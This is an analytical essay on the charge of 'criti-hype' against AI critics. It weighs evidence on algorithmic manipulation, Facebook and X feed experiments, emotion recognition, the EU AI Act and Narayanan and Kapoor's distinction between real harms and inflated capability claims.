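# Criti-hype as a charge against AI ethics critiques of capability

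## What criti-hype means and what the charge asserts

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that depends on exaggerated claims about that technology and helps to spread them. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Cory Doctorow has used it to argue that Meta exaggerates its power over what people buy. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, applies it to critics who accept the claims made for emotion-recognition software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use the term. All of them accuse some writers on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) of believing the technology's advertising.

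Scholars disagree about what counts as hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats it as talk about the future that promises too much and always benefits some people at the expense of others. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) count something as hype only when a language of revolutions and breakthroughs coincides with a rise in media attention. Some scholars include dystopian fears while others include only enthusiasm, and this difference matters when measuring hype.

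For most purposes, hype can be defined as a claim about what a technology does, or will soon do, that goes beyond the evidence. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* points out that calling something hype is itself a technical claim about feasibility or fact. The dispute is therefore over a capability claim, meaning a statement about what a system can do. "This software detects lying" is a capability claim, whereas "This software makes honest people lose jobs" is a claim about harm, which can be true even if the software can't detect lying.

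Vinsel was writing about more than AI. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the passage in which he lists self-driving cars, genetic engineering, the "sharing economy", blockchain and cryptocurrencies. Entrepreneurs and their publicists announce that such technologies will soon transform society. The critics he complains about accept this prediction but replace the promised benefits with dangers, as if they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". He blamed academics as well as journalists. Since at least the 1990s, he wrote, university researchers have won grants to study the social and moral side of one emerging technology after another, and many of them, though not all, repeated or even enlarged the industry's promises in that work.

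### Wishful worries and the choice of topic

In 2019 the historian David Brock drew a related contrast between "wishful worries" and "actual agonies". A wishful worry is an imagined problem that draws attention away from present ones. SuperHi lists Brock's three examples: what the right universal basic income will be when robots do all the work, how people will fight boredom when biotechnology greatly extends their lives, and what ethical dilemmas will arise when brain implants make some of us superheroes. Each question assumes that the technology will succeed.

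In April 2024, Vinsel returned to the subject in a piece criticising how critical researchers choose what to study. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University, describes it in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post republished on the NEPC website. Vinsel criticised academics who denounce technological injustice in public but spend their research time on "barely existing" technologies. Fashionable topics attract citations, book contracts and grants. Vinsel wants researchers to start with suffering, such as bad housing, dirty water, no access to medicine or chronic stress, and only then ask how technology is involved. His model is Julia Ticona, who recruited precarious workers in phone shops, gas stations and convenience stores and slowly learned how they used their phones in their working lives. She reported less about people lacking the latest apps than about the harms of being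 tied into a digital labour market that profits from inequality.

Selwyn applies this to his own field and admits that it is tempting to add another critique of emotion detection or brain-wave headbands in classrooms without checking how many schools use them. He says hardly any do. He sees some value in watching for emerging technologies, but doubts that critics' takedowns are the reason these products have failed to spread.

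This complaint is separate from the charge of exaggeration, although the two usually appear together. A scholar who accurately describes what a rare technology can do may still be criticized for spending time on it. A critic can also exaggerate the powers of a technology that half the population uses every day.

### Four claims in one accusation

Someone who calls a piece of writing criti-hype is really making four claims, and they need different evidence:

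1. The critic asserts that a system has some capability.
2. The evidence does not support that assertion.
3. Repeating it helps whoever sells the system.
4. It draws attention away from harms that exist.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells software that scores recorded job interviews, and claims in its brochure that the software can reveal each applicant's honesty and drive from their face and voice. A critic then publishes an article warning that employers can now read applicants' minds and that their thoughts are no longer private.

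In this example, the critic did assert the capability. The critic would not have done so if the article had said "the company claims its software can read minds", or "if this worked, employers would know what applicants were thinking". A reporter quoting a brochure, or a lawyer reasoning about a hypothetical, has not vouched for the product. Because the charge depends on such differences in wording, anyone who makes it ought to quote the sentence.

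Settling claim 2, that the evidence is lacking, requires testing the software. Suppose a laboratory records two hundred people, tells half of them to lie, and finds that the software picks out the liars about as well as chance would. Then the critic was wrong. This is true whether the critic was sincere, wanted to sell a book or secretly worked for a rival firm, because motive doesn't affect how the software scores the recordings. Motive may explain why someone repeated a falsehood, but it cannot show that the statement was false. Critics who dismiss a vendor's results because the vendor wants money are making the same mistake. The result may also not hold for later versions. A test of the 2021 version is weak evidence about the 2026 version, because AI can change greatly between versions.

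If an employer rejects every applicant below a certain score, and the score is noise, people lose jobs for no reason. They probably never learn why, and they have nothing to appeal against. This harm is real, and it happens because the capability is missing. In *two failure modes of emerging technologies*, written soon after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, David Karpf distinguishes two ways a technology can do damage. It can work as advertised at a larger scale, as when men slipped Apple's AirTag trackers into women's bags. Or it can fail inside an institution that relies on it, as in Virginia Eubanks's book on automated welfare systems, where bad data led to bad inferences that nobody outside could inspect. Karpf recalls spending a semester pressing a student to decide whether the data company Palantir was a frighteningly effective arm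 of the surveillance state or its products were no good, since the student believed both.

Which criticism legislators believe affects the remedy they choose. A legislator who believes the mind-reading article may pass a law to protect private thoughts but leave the interview software in use, rejecting people at random. A legislator who has seen the coin-toss result will ask why anyone is allowed to sell the software. Correcting the hype can only help so much, however. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* objects that removing all the hype would solve hardly any problems, because the trouble lies in the political projects that AI serves. An employer who wants to reject nine in ten applicants can do so with a crude filter that nobody has oversold.

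In the invented case, distraction would mean that readers who worry about the privacy of thought pay less attention to the rejected applicants. The best test so far concerns a different warning, that AI may destroy humanity. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is fairly strong evidence against distraction in individual readers. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time, which, unlike a survey respondent's capacity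 for worry, are plainly limited.

### Does criticism help the seller?

Under claim 3, criti-hype is worse than an ordinary factual mistake, which a critic can correct, because a critic who has been doing the vendor's marketing has harmed the cause. Many people assert that this happens. Selwyn argues that many educational technology firms mainly want to develop the *idea* of a product well enough to attract investors, so sustained critical attention keeps the idea alive. Karpf thinks the open letter promoted the companies it criticised. Sharma expects talk of all-seeing emotion recognition to speed up its sale. For *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who helped to found a research group on hype. Bareis argued that criticising a sensational claim also stages it, and admitted that the group was still trying to work out what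 to do about that.

There seems to be no study that tests whether critical coverage of an AI product makes people more likely to believe the product works, use it or invest in it. The mechanism is plausible, but people state it with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) come closest to analysing the question in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A *Nature* editorial had argued that doomsday talk about AI encourages investment. They grant that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that the talk caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the alarm. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter, so they are not disinterested, but by the rule about motives above,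 that doesn't weaken their argument. Its real limit is that it shows only a lack of evidence for the effect, which is not very informative if nobody has looked for it.

Marketing research offers some analogies. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* combined sales data with experiments and argued that bad publicity can raise sales by making more people aware that a product exists. If so, the effect should be largest for products few buyers have heard of, which fits an obscure interview-scoring firm much better than it fits Meta. Söylemez, Ersen and Taşabat provide a closer analogy to criti-hype. They gave participants a negative story that improved perceptions of a brand's performance but damaged perceptions of its values, which is roughly what an article does when it calls a product both brilliant and wicked. Neither study involved AI or its critics, and it would take much more evidence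 to conclude that warning people about mind-reading software helps sell it.

Other evidence leans mildly the other way. In a survey of students, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) found the least willingness to adopt AI where students saw the most risk. Autonomous weapons scored 3.45 for risk and 2.95 for willingness, while scenarios about social inequality scored 2.43 and 3.86. But this is a correlation, and it bears on adoption rather than belief, since a student may reject an autonomous weapon because they are sure it works. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants. Brief warnings about AI persuasion cut its effect on attitudes and beliefs by about 48 per cent and produced no significant change in trust in generative AI. However, participants were not asked whether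 the warnings had made AI seem more powerful, as the charge predicts.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give one group of personnel managers the article about mind-reading, a second group an article reporting the coin-toss result, and a third group nothing, then ask all of them how accurate they think the software is and what they would pay for it. If Selwyn is right, investors are the audience that matters, but they would be harder to recruit.

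### What three American newspapers printed

The charge also assumes that the press is full of dramatic claims about AI and that critics absorb them. Vicsek and colleagues tested part of this assumption. They collected all 208 articles with AI as a central topic that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published from July 2021 to June 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT changed AI coverage. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it stressed benefits or costs, whom it quoted, and whether it used the rhetoric of hype (grandiose hopes) or of disappointment (AI falling short of earlier promises).

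Most articles used neither, and disappointment was more common than hype. Over half mentioned shortcomings in what AI could do. Only five of the 208 raised the fear of mass unemployment, and only a few raised the fear that AI might end humanity. Where hype appeared, it often took up a sentence or two and was linked to someone from the industry with a stake in the product. Articles that quoted only people invested in the product stressed benefits 71 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for articles that quoted no such people.

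Some of the best-known critics in the sample did the reverse of what Vinsel describes by attacking the capability claim. In a *Washington Post* article of June 2022, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both worked on AI ethics at Google, urged journalists to stop falling for seemingly magical systems and to hold companies to account. Any criti-hype in these three papers that year was not typical of AI ethics.

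The study is of limited further use in assessing the charge, partly because Vicsek and colleagues counted only positive expectations as hype. An article announcing that AI had become all-powerful and terrible would not have counted, although the charge is about articles of that kind. They acknowledge that they left out what other scholars call "doomsday hype", but argue that this matters little because such material was scarce in the year they studied. They think it grew after ChatGPT. The sample also covered only three elite newspapers over twelve months, so it cannot represent television, social media or academic journals.

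The study's larger limit is that counting what newspapers printed cannot show what anyone believed, bought or funded after reading it. The researchers note that audiences rarely just adopt the frame a journalist offers. Corvinus University of Budapest's press release for the study, *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology* (2026), nonetheless stated that optimistic or pessimistic coverage strongly influences expectations about AI. That may be true, but the researchers coded articles and did not survey readers.

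## The case that critics overstate algorithmic manipulation and emotion recognition

Algorithmic manipulation means changing what people think or do by automatically selecting the posts or advertisements they see, in ways they do not notice or control. Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has made perhaps the boldest scholarly claim about it. Her *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* argues that Google learned around 2001 to collect more data about its users' behaviour than its search engine needed. Google used the surplus to predict what people would do and sold the predictions to advertisers. In Zuboff's account, competition then pushed Google and its imitators to seek ever more certain predictions, and eventually to intervene in the behaviour itself. In Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she said that these companies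 "tune, herd, and condition our behavior with subtle and subliminal cues", and called this a "means of behavioral modification" that erodes democracy from within. Her *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (2022) counts Donald Trump's 2016 campaign among the "novel achievements in remote behavioral actuation".

Few people dispute that the companies collect the data and sell predictions based on it. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, which shows that advertisers wanted what it was selling, but not that Google could modify behaviour, since advertisers can pay for things that don't work.

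### Finding people and changing their minds

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow wrote a short book against the claim about behaviour modification. In a summary that Boing Boing published in 2020, he shared Zuboff's alarm about the companies' influence but denied that they had built a "mind-control ray". He argued that surveillance helps advertisers find people. A maker of cheerleading uniforms can advertise to cheerleaders, and a maker of quack remedies can advertise to people who already distrust vaccines. In his view, the companies' real power comes from monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people believe them because it is dominant. Because Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone will run, the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected users' privacy.

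The disagreement affects what governments should do. Zuboff wants new laws aimed at the methods of surveillance capitalism, in addition to privacy and antitrust law. In CJR's *How can we fight surveillance capitalism?* (2020), Doctorow called for blocking mergers, breaking up the largest companies and forcing them to let rival services connect to theirs. He warned that some rules protect the largest companies because only they can afford to comply.

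Doctorow applied Vinsel's word to Barack Obama in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, after a 2022 speech in which Obama blamed "the algorithm" for conspiratorial thinking. Doctorow found it strange that people who think tech companies lie about every other part of their advertising business believe them when they say the advertisements work. This justifies suspicion but doesn't show that the advertisements fail. His better evidence is that Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no fall in sales. But that is one company whose products most shoppers already know, and its sales don't show whether online advertising works in politics.

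Finding people is also hard to separate from changing what they do. Suppose an automated system uses a frightened parent's browsing to select an advertisement for a fake vaccine card, and the parent buys one. The system did not create the fear, but the parent would not have bought the card without the system. This fits the definition of algorithmic manipulation. Doctorow has described a weaker and more believable version of what Zuboff fears.

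The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that surveillance capitalism is incompatible with a free society and that tolerating monopolies is also extremely damaging. He offered no evidence about persuasion, but his position doesn't need much, because secretly watching people can be wrong even if the watcher is bad at selling them things. Doctorow accepts part of this, since he thinks powerful people can use the companies' files to neutralise their opponents.

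### Facebook's experiments on voting and mood

Much of the argument about persuasion has focused on an experiment that Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided every adult American who opened the site that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, with a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,000 saw the same reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

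Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw a reminder to vote with their friends' faces than among people who saw no reminder. The standard error was 0.17, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues also found that people were more likely to vote if a close friend had seen the reminder with faces. They estimated that it produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population.

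Doctorow mixes two different results when he writes that Facebook persuaded 280,000 people out of 61 million, an effect of 0.39 per cent. The 0.39 per cent is the direct effect on people who saw the faces, whereas the 280,000 is the estimate for votes gained through friends, and is 0.46 per cent of 61 million. The total of 340,000 votes would be 0.56 per cent, still a small effect. However, the estimate of 60,000 direct votes is cautious, because it leaves out users whom the researchers could not match to a voting record. If the message had worked equally well on all 60 million people who saw it, it would have produced about 234,000 votes directly, but Bond and colleagues thought it unclear whether the effect on unmatched users was the same size.

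Doctorow's more serious mistake is to infer from a small effect that there is no danger. He says American elections "aren't decided by 0.39% margins", but some are. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, less than 0.01 per cent of the votes cast there. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.24 per cent and Arizona by about 0.31 per cent. Doctorow grants that 280,000 votes in a single state could have changed several recent elections, and replies that Facebook's extra votes were spread across the country. But they were spread out because Facebook showed the message to almost everybody.

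A company that wanted to help one candidate could remind only that candidate's likely supporters to vote. In a hypothetical state with five million eligible voters, all on Facebook and evenly divided between two candidates, reminding one side would add about 9,750 votes at the 2010 rate, before counting any effect on friends. That is eighteen times Bush's margin in Florida and slightly less than the 10,457 votes by which Biden won Arizona. There is no evidence here that Facebook has done this, and it would have to guess people's loyalties correctly. But the method relies on finding the right people rather than on mind control, and Doctorow agrees that the platforms are good at finding them.

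Doctorow also expected the effect to fade with repetition, as it had for banner advertisements. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) had already reported a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08 per cent for those assigned to receive the messages and 73.91 per cent for those assigned to receive none. This difference could have been chance, but after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate was 0.24 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the messages produced 270,000 extra votes. The effect per person was smaller than in 2010, but the difference was not statistically significant, and reminders usually work less well in presidential elections. The experiment therefore gives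 little support to Doctorow's prediction, although two reminders in two years are not much repetition.

The other famous Facebook experiment was about mood. For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock hid some of the posts containing positive or negative words from the feeds of 689,003 users (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what those users wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, of similar size. The average user wrote about 177 words that week, so hiding positive posts meant roughly one fewer positive word for every six people.

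The researchers called this emotional contagion, but they counted words and did not ask people how they felt. Someone whose friends sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Facebook can control emotions, though it is much better evidence that the company was willing to try without telling anyone. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an expression of concern that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out, a concern that would apply even if the experiment had found no effect.

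### Newer experiments on X

These experiments are more than a decade old, and neither tested whether a feed changes political opinions. Two recent experiments on X did. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving these posts down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others.

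The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed these feelings by 2.11 degrees, and seeing more cooled them by 2.48, though both confidence intervals came close to zero. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, which makes two degrees sound larger, but they don't know how long the change lasted. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while reading the more hostile feed, but this effect was no longer detectable in the survey afterwards. Some 74 per cent noticed no impact on their experience of X, so most people seem not to have detected the influence.

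However, the researchers, not X, reordered these feeds. The experiment shows what a ranking system could do to people, but not what X's own system was doing. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that X already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts attract more engagement than others. Yet they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which makes their suspicion less convincing.

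For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people supported or on their hostility to the other side.

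Turning the algorithm off did not change the opinions of people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and kept seeing their posts after returning to a chronological feed. This may also explain why an earlier study found no political effect from switching off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. Critics of Zuboff could reasonably have cited that study as evidence that feeds don't matter, but it now looks weaker because switching off an algorithm does not undo its earlier effects.

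Still, only a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. If so, Doctorow was right that platforms are best at influencing people who are already receptive. But those people's opinions did change, and he was wrong to call such influence mostly bunk.

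On this evidence, a feed can shift some opinions a little without people noticing. Zuboff's language of herding and conditioning suggests much more control, and none of these experiments tested whether anyone "actuated" voters for Trump in 2016. The charge of criti-hype is fair against that phrase, but not against the general warning that platforms influence politics.

### Emotion recognition and the senator

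Emotion recognition software is supposed to infer what a person feels from the face, voice or body. Sharma treats it as an example of "Impossible AI", systems sold to do a task that no system could do. Amazon and Microsoft have both offered software for predicting emotions. The Israeli company Faception goes further and claims it can tell from a photograph whether somebody is a terrorist, which it describes as "objective like blood testing".

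Sharma's example of criti-hype is Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who worried in 2021 that emotion recognition would help governments spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma fears that legislators who believed this might ban the software only at protests, and that Merkley's apparent endorsement might help manufacturers sell it to employers and detectives.

The argument is plausible, but the example is weak support for it. Sharma paraphrases Merkley without quoting him, so a reader can't tell whether the senator said the software works or only feared what would happen if it did, and the narrow ban is hypothetical. Someone could also give the warning without believing the software works, since a government that trusts a useless detector may arrest the wrong people.

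A senator's views are also weak evidence of what AI ethics researchers think. As Sharma's own history shows, those researchers had been attacking the capability claim for years. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, said emotion recognition rested on "markedly shaky foundations" and asked for a ban on its use in high-stakes decisions. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, told a congressional committee in January 2020 that the technology recalled discredited pseudoscience. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, generalised the point by criticising the habit of assuming that an AI system works and asking only whether it is fair or safe. Sharma builds on this functionality critique, the objection that a system does not do what its makers claim. By 2023 another senator, Ron Wyden, was calling emotion detection "bunk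 science".

A better target for Sharma's charge appears in the same paper. Kim and colleagues (2021) showed that emotion recognition performed differently across age groups, and recommended more inclusive development to fulfil the "potential for facial emotion recognition". Such fairness research can imply that a product needs only a few repairs. Sharma sees the same problem in official discussions that treat emotion recognition purely as a matter of bias. Scholars do accept the capability claim here, although they write nothing like the "hellscapes" Vinsel complained about.

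### Reading a face and knowing a feeling

Whether emotion recognition software works depends on the task. A program can be excellent at labeling the expression in a photograph, such as calling it a scowl or choosing "angry" where most viewers would, but poor at inferring what the person felt.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on facial expressions and emotion by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same expression can also accompany different emotions, or none. Somebody may scowl because they are concentrating or because the sun is in their eyes. To pick out a dissident, software would have to infer anger from a scowl,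 and then infer that the anger was directed at the government.

This is strong evidence against using faces to decide whom to hire or question, but it doesn't quite show that the task is impossible, because the link between facial expressions and emotions is still better than chance. Sharma accepts that many people in research and industry regard the problem as "a hurdle, not a wall". Sharma doesn't try to prove them wrong, and provisionally takes the list of impossible systems from other writers.

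The AI models of 2026 are far better at describing images than those of 2019, but a high score for labelling expressions would not answer Barrett's objection. Researchers would need an independent record of what people felt, and would need to test them in ordinary life instead of asking actors to pose. A model that is also given what someone has just said and what has just happened to them has much more evidence than a face alone provides. The 2019 review doesn't settle how well such a model could do.

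### What the European Union banned

Sharma presents the European Union's AI Act as a success for critics who avoided criti-hype. The first draft, from 2021, mostly required companies to tell people when using emotion recognition on them. Campaigners argued that the technology had little scientific basis, and the final law banned it at work and in education. Sharma adds that the law exempted uses to "detect, prevent, and investigate criminal offenses".

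The last part is slightly wrong. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has no exception for criminal investigations. The wording about criminal offences comes from Article 50, which requires organisations to inform people exposed to emotion recognition and exempts some lawful police uses from that duty. The police can still use the software on suspects because the ban covers only work and education.

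Sharma also says that early drafts concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, a "wishful worry", until campaigners redirected attention to real harms. Yet the final Article 5 still prohibits harmful subliminal and manipulative techniques, alongside the ban on emotion recognition, so in this case, at least, the more speculative fear did not keep lawmakers from addressing the practical one.

The Act also casts doubt on Sharma's explanation of narrow bans. Its preamble gives the reasons Sharma wants legislators to give: serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, its limited reliability, and variation in how people express emotions. Those reasons apply as much in a police station as in an office. European legislators accepted the functionality critique but still passed a ban that doesn't cover the police, which Sharma attributes to political compromise.

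## How Narayanan and Kapoor separate real harms from inflated capability claims

European legislators banned emotion recognition in the workplace partly because they doubted that it works. In a talk at MIT that Murray describes in *How to spot real value in AI*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggested asking whether any AI tool does what its seller promises, and whether it could hurt people even if it does.

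Narayanan was there to discuss *AI Snake Oil*, the 2024 book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer. By AI snake oil they mean AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. Examples from their book, talks and interviews fit all four combinations of answers:

| | Could do serious harm | Unlikely to do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Works as claimed | Facial recognition; apps that turn a photograph into fake pornography | Spellcheck; autocomplete |
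| Does not work as claimed | Detectors of AI-written homework; software that scores job applicants from a video | Early shopping agents |

Shopping agents are the least certain case. Narayanan called such products "pretty much dead on arrival" because they were unreliable. An unreliable agent does little harm if nobody uses it, but it could do a lot of harm if someone gives it their credit card.

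Cheating detectors often flag the wrong students, especially non-native English speakers. The video software is a real example of the kind of product sold by the hypothetical interview company described earlier. Its makers claim it can judge personality from 30 seconds of speech and body language. Narayanan called it "an elaborate random-number generator" because adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a pair of glasses radically changed the scores. A critic who warned that either product is too perceptive would be overstating what it can do.

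Facial recognition, which identifies people rather than their emotions, needs a different criticism. Narayanan said that mass surveillance with it "now works really, really well", and that this is part of why it is harmful. Critics who object only to its mistakes will have no objection left once it stops making them. A warning about what accurate facial recognition lets a government do isn't criti-hype, however alarming it sounds, because the capability exists.

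Whether a tool works "as claimed" also depends on which claim one tests, because software can do what the fine print says and still fall far short of its marketing. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a hostile review of the book, repeats the book's observation that developers often add fine print telling buyers to keep a human in charge, knowing that buyers won't.

Narayanan told the MIT audience that tools for deciding whom to detain before trial are less than 70 per cent accurate at best, "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin". Seventy per cent is a good deal better than a coin, but the figure means little without knowing how many defendants would stay out of trouble if released. If 70 per cent would, a judge who released everybody would be right just as often.

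### Why predictive and generative AI need separate verdicts

Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft, and people argue about whether vehicles are safe. They think the word "AI" causes the same confusion. Their book, *AI Snake Oil*, therefore gives separate chapters to predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to people so that an institution can decide how to treat them, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In the Princeton Engineering interview *‘AI Snake Oil’*, Kapoor said that generative AI had improved impressively year after year, while predictive AI relied on decades-old tools.

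Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about predictive AI are mostly about predicting people. Whether someone will do well in a job or commit another crime depends on events that haven't happened yet and on facts nobody thought to record. *AI Snake Oil* discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, which had disappointing results. Institutions rely on such predictions anyway. Narayanan mentioned software that forecasts a hospital stay of exactly 17 days, after which an insurer may stop paying for a patient who is still ill.

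This makes the case against predictive AI more durable than a case against any particular chatbot. A better language model may write a better summary of a job application, but it can't find facts that would predict success if the application doesn't contain them. The distinction between predictive and generative AI is becoming harder to apply, though, because an employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is using generative AI to make a prediction.

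The New Republic's reviewer thinks the two researchers are naive about why institutions buy software that doesn't work. Narayanan's explanation, in Hendrix's 2024 interview *AI Snake Oil*, was that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". A personnel department that needs to cut a thousand applications to ten can do it even with random numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's book suggests partial lotteries for some of these decisions, which would at least make the randomness explicit. The reviewer replies that police departments and border agencies aren't broken in this sense. They want surveillance and control, and software that sends officers to the neighbourhoods they already patrol gives them a justification whether or not it predicts crime. The reviewer also complains that the book almost ignores the military, although the US Navy paid for an early neural-network machine in 1958 and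 the CIA later used it to look for targets.

This objection applies better to the book's remedies than to Narayanan's two questions, which already allow for a tool that does exactly what the police want. But the questions leave out whom the tool is supposed to work for. Hiring software can be useless at judging applicants and still do what the personnel department bought it to do. A test showing that the scores are random won't stop a buyer who wanted an excuse for its decisions, though it may stop one who wanted accuracy.

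### The letter about pausing AI

Narayanan and Kapoor applied the word criti-hype to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 signatories asked for a six-month pause in training language models more powerful than GPT-4. They responded in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that preceded their book of the same name. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought the signatories had focused on the wrong version of each.

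The signatories feared that machines would flood the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that lies are easy to write but hard to get in front of people. They worried more about people trusting a chatbot's mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

The signatories asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs". Narayanan and Kapoor expected a subtler effect, with a few companies gaining power at workers' expense. They pointed to artists whose pictures were used to train image generators without payment or credit, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.

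Narayanan and Kapoor feared security flaws rather than the loss of control of civilisation that worried the signatories. Users had already got nearly every chatbot to reveal confidential details. A hacked assistant with access to other software could expose someone's personal data or shut down systems. None of this required a more capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted regulators to use product safety and consumer protection law, because a model small enough to run on a laptop is very hard to contain.

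Narayanan and Kapoor used the word criti-hype for only one of the letter's statements, that AI systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The letter's source was OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4, a model released amid publicity about its scores on exams for lawyers and doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that scores on exams written for humans are weak evidence of how useful a model is in the real world. The statement asserts a capability, whereas the letter's more frightening passages are mostly questions about what people ought to build.

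Narayanan and Kapoor offered much less support for their claim that the exaggeration helped AI companies and diverted resources from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments found no distraction from those harms among ordinary readers, but didn't study whether resources were diverted.

The letter came from people worried about AI safety, here meaning catastrophe and loss of control, while most of the present harms in the post are familiar from AI ethics. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others as further reading. But their argument about propaganda applies no matter who raises the fear. Someone in AI ethics who warns that generated fakes will swing elections also assumes that making lies easier to produce will change more minds.

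### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum was calling misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, with AI making it worse. After that year's elections, Narayanan and Kapoor checked that warning in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took every case in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a collection of known uses of AI in elections worldwide, and classified each by whether somebody intended to deceive. They counted fake videos of candidates saying things they never said as deceptive, but not parody, openly translated speeches or chatbot errors.

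Half of the 78 cases (39) involved no deceptive intent. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to want to improve their campaign material rather than mislead voters. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to avoid government retribution.

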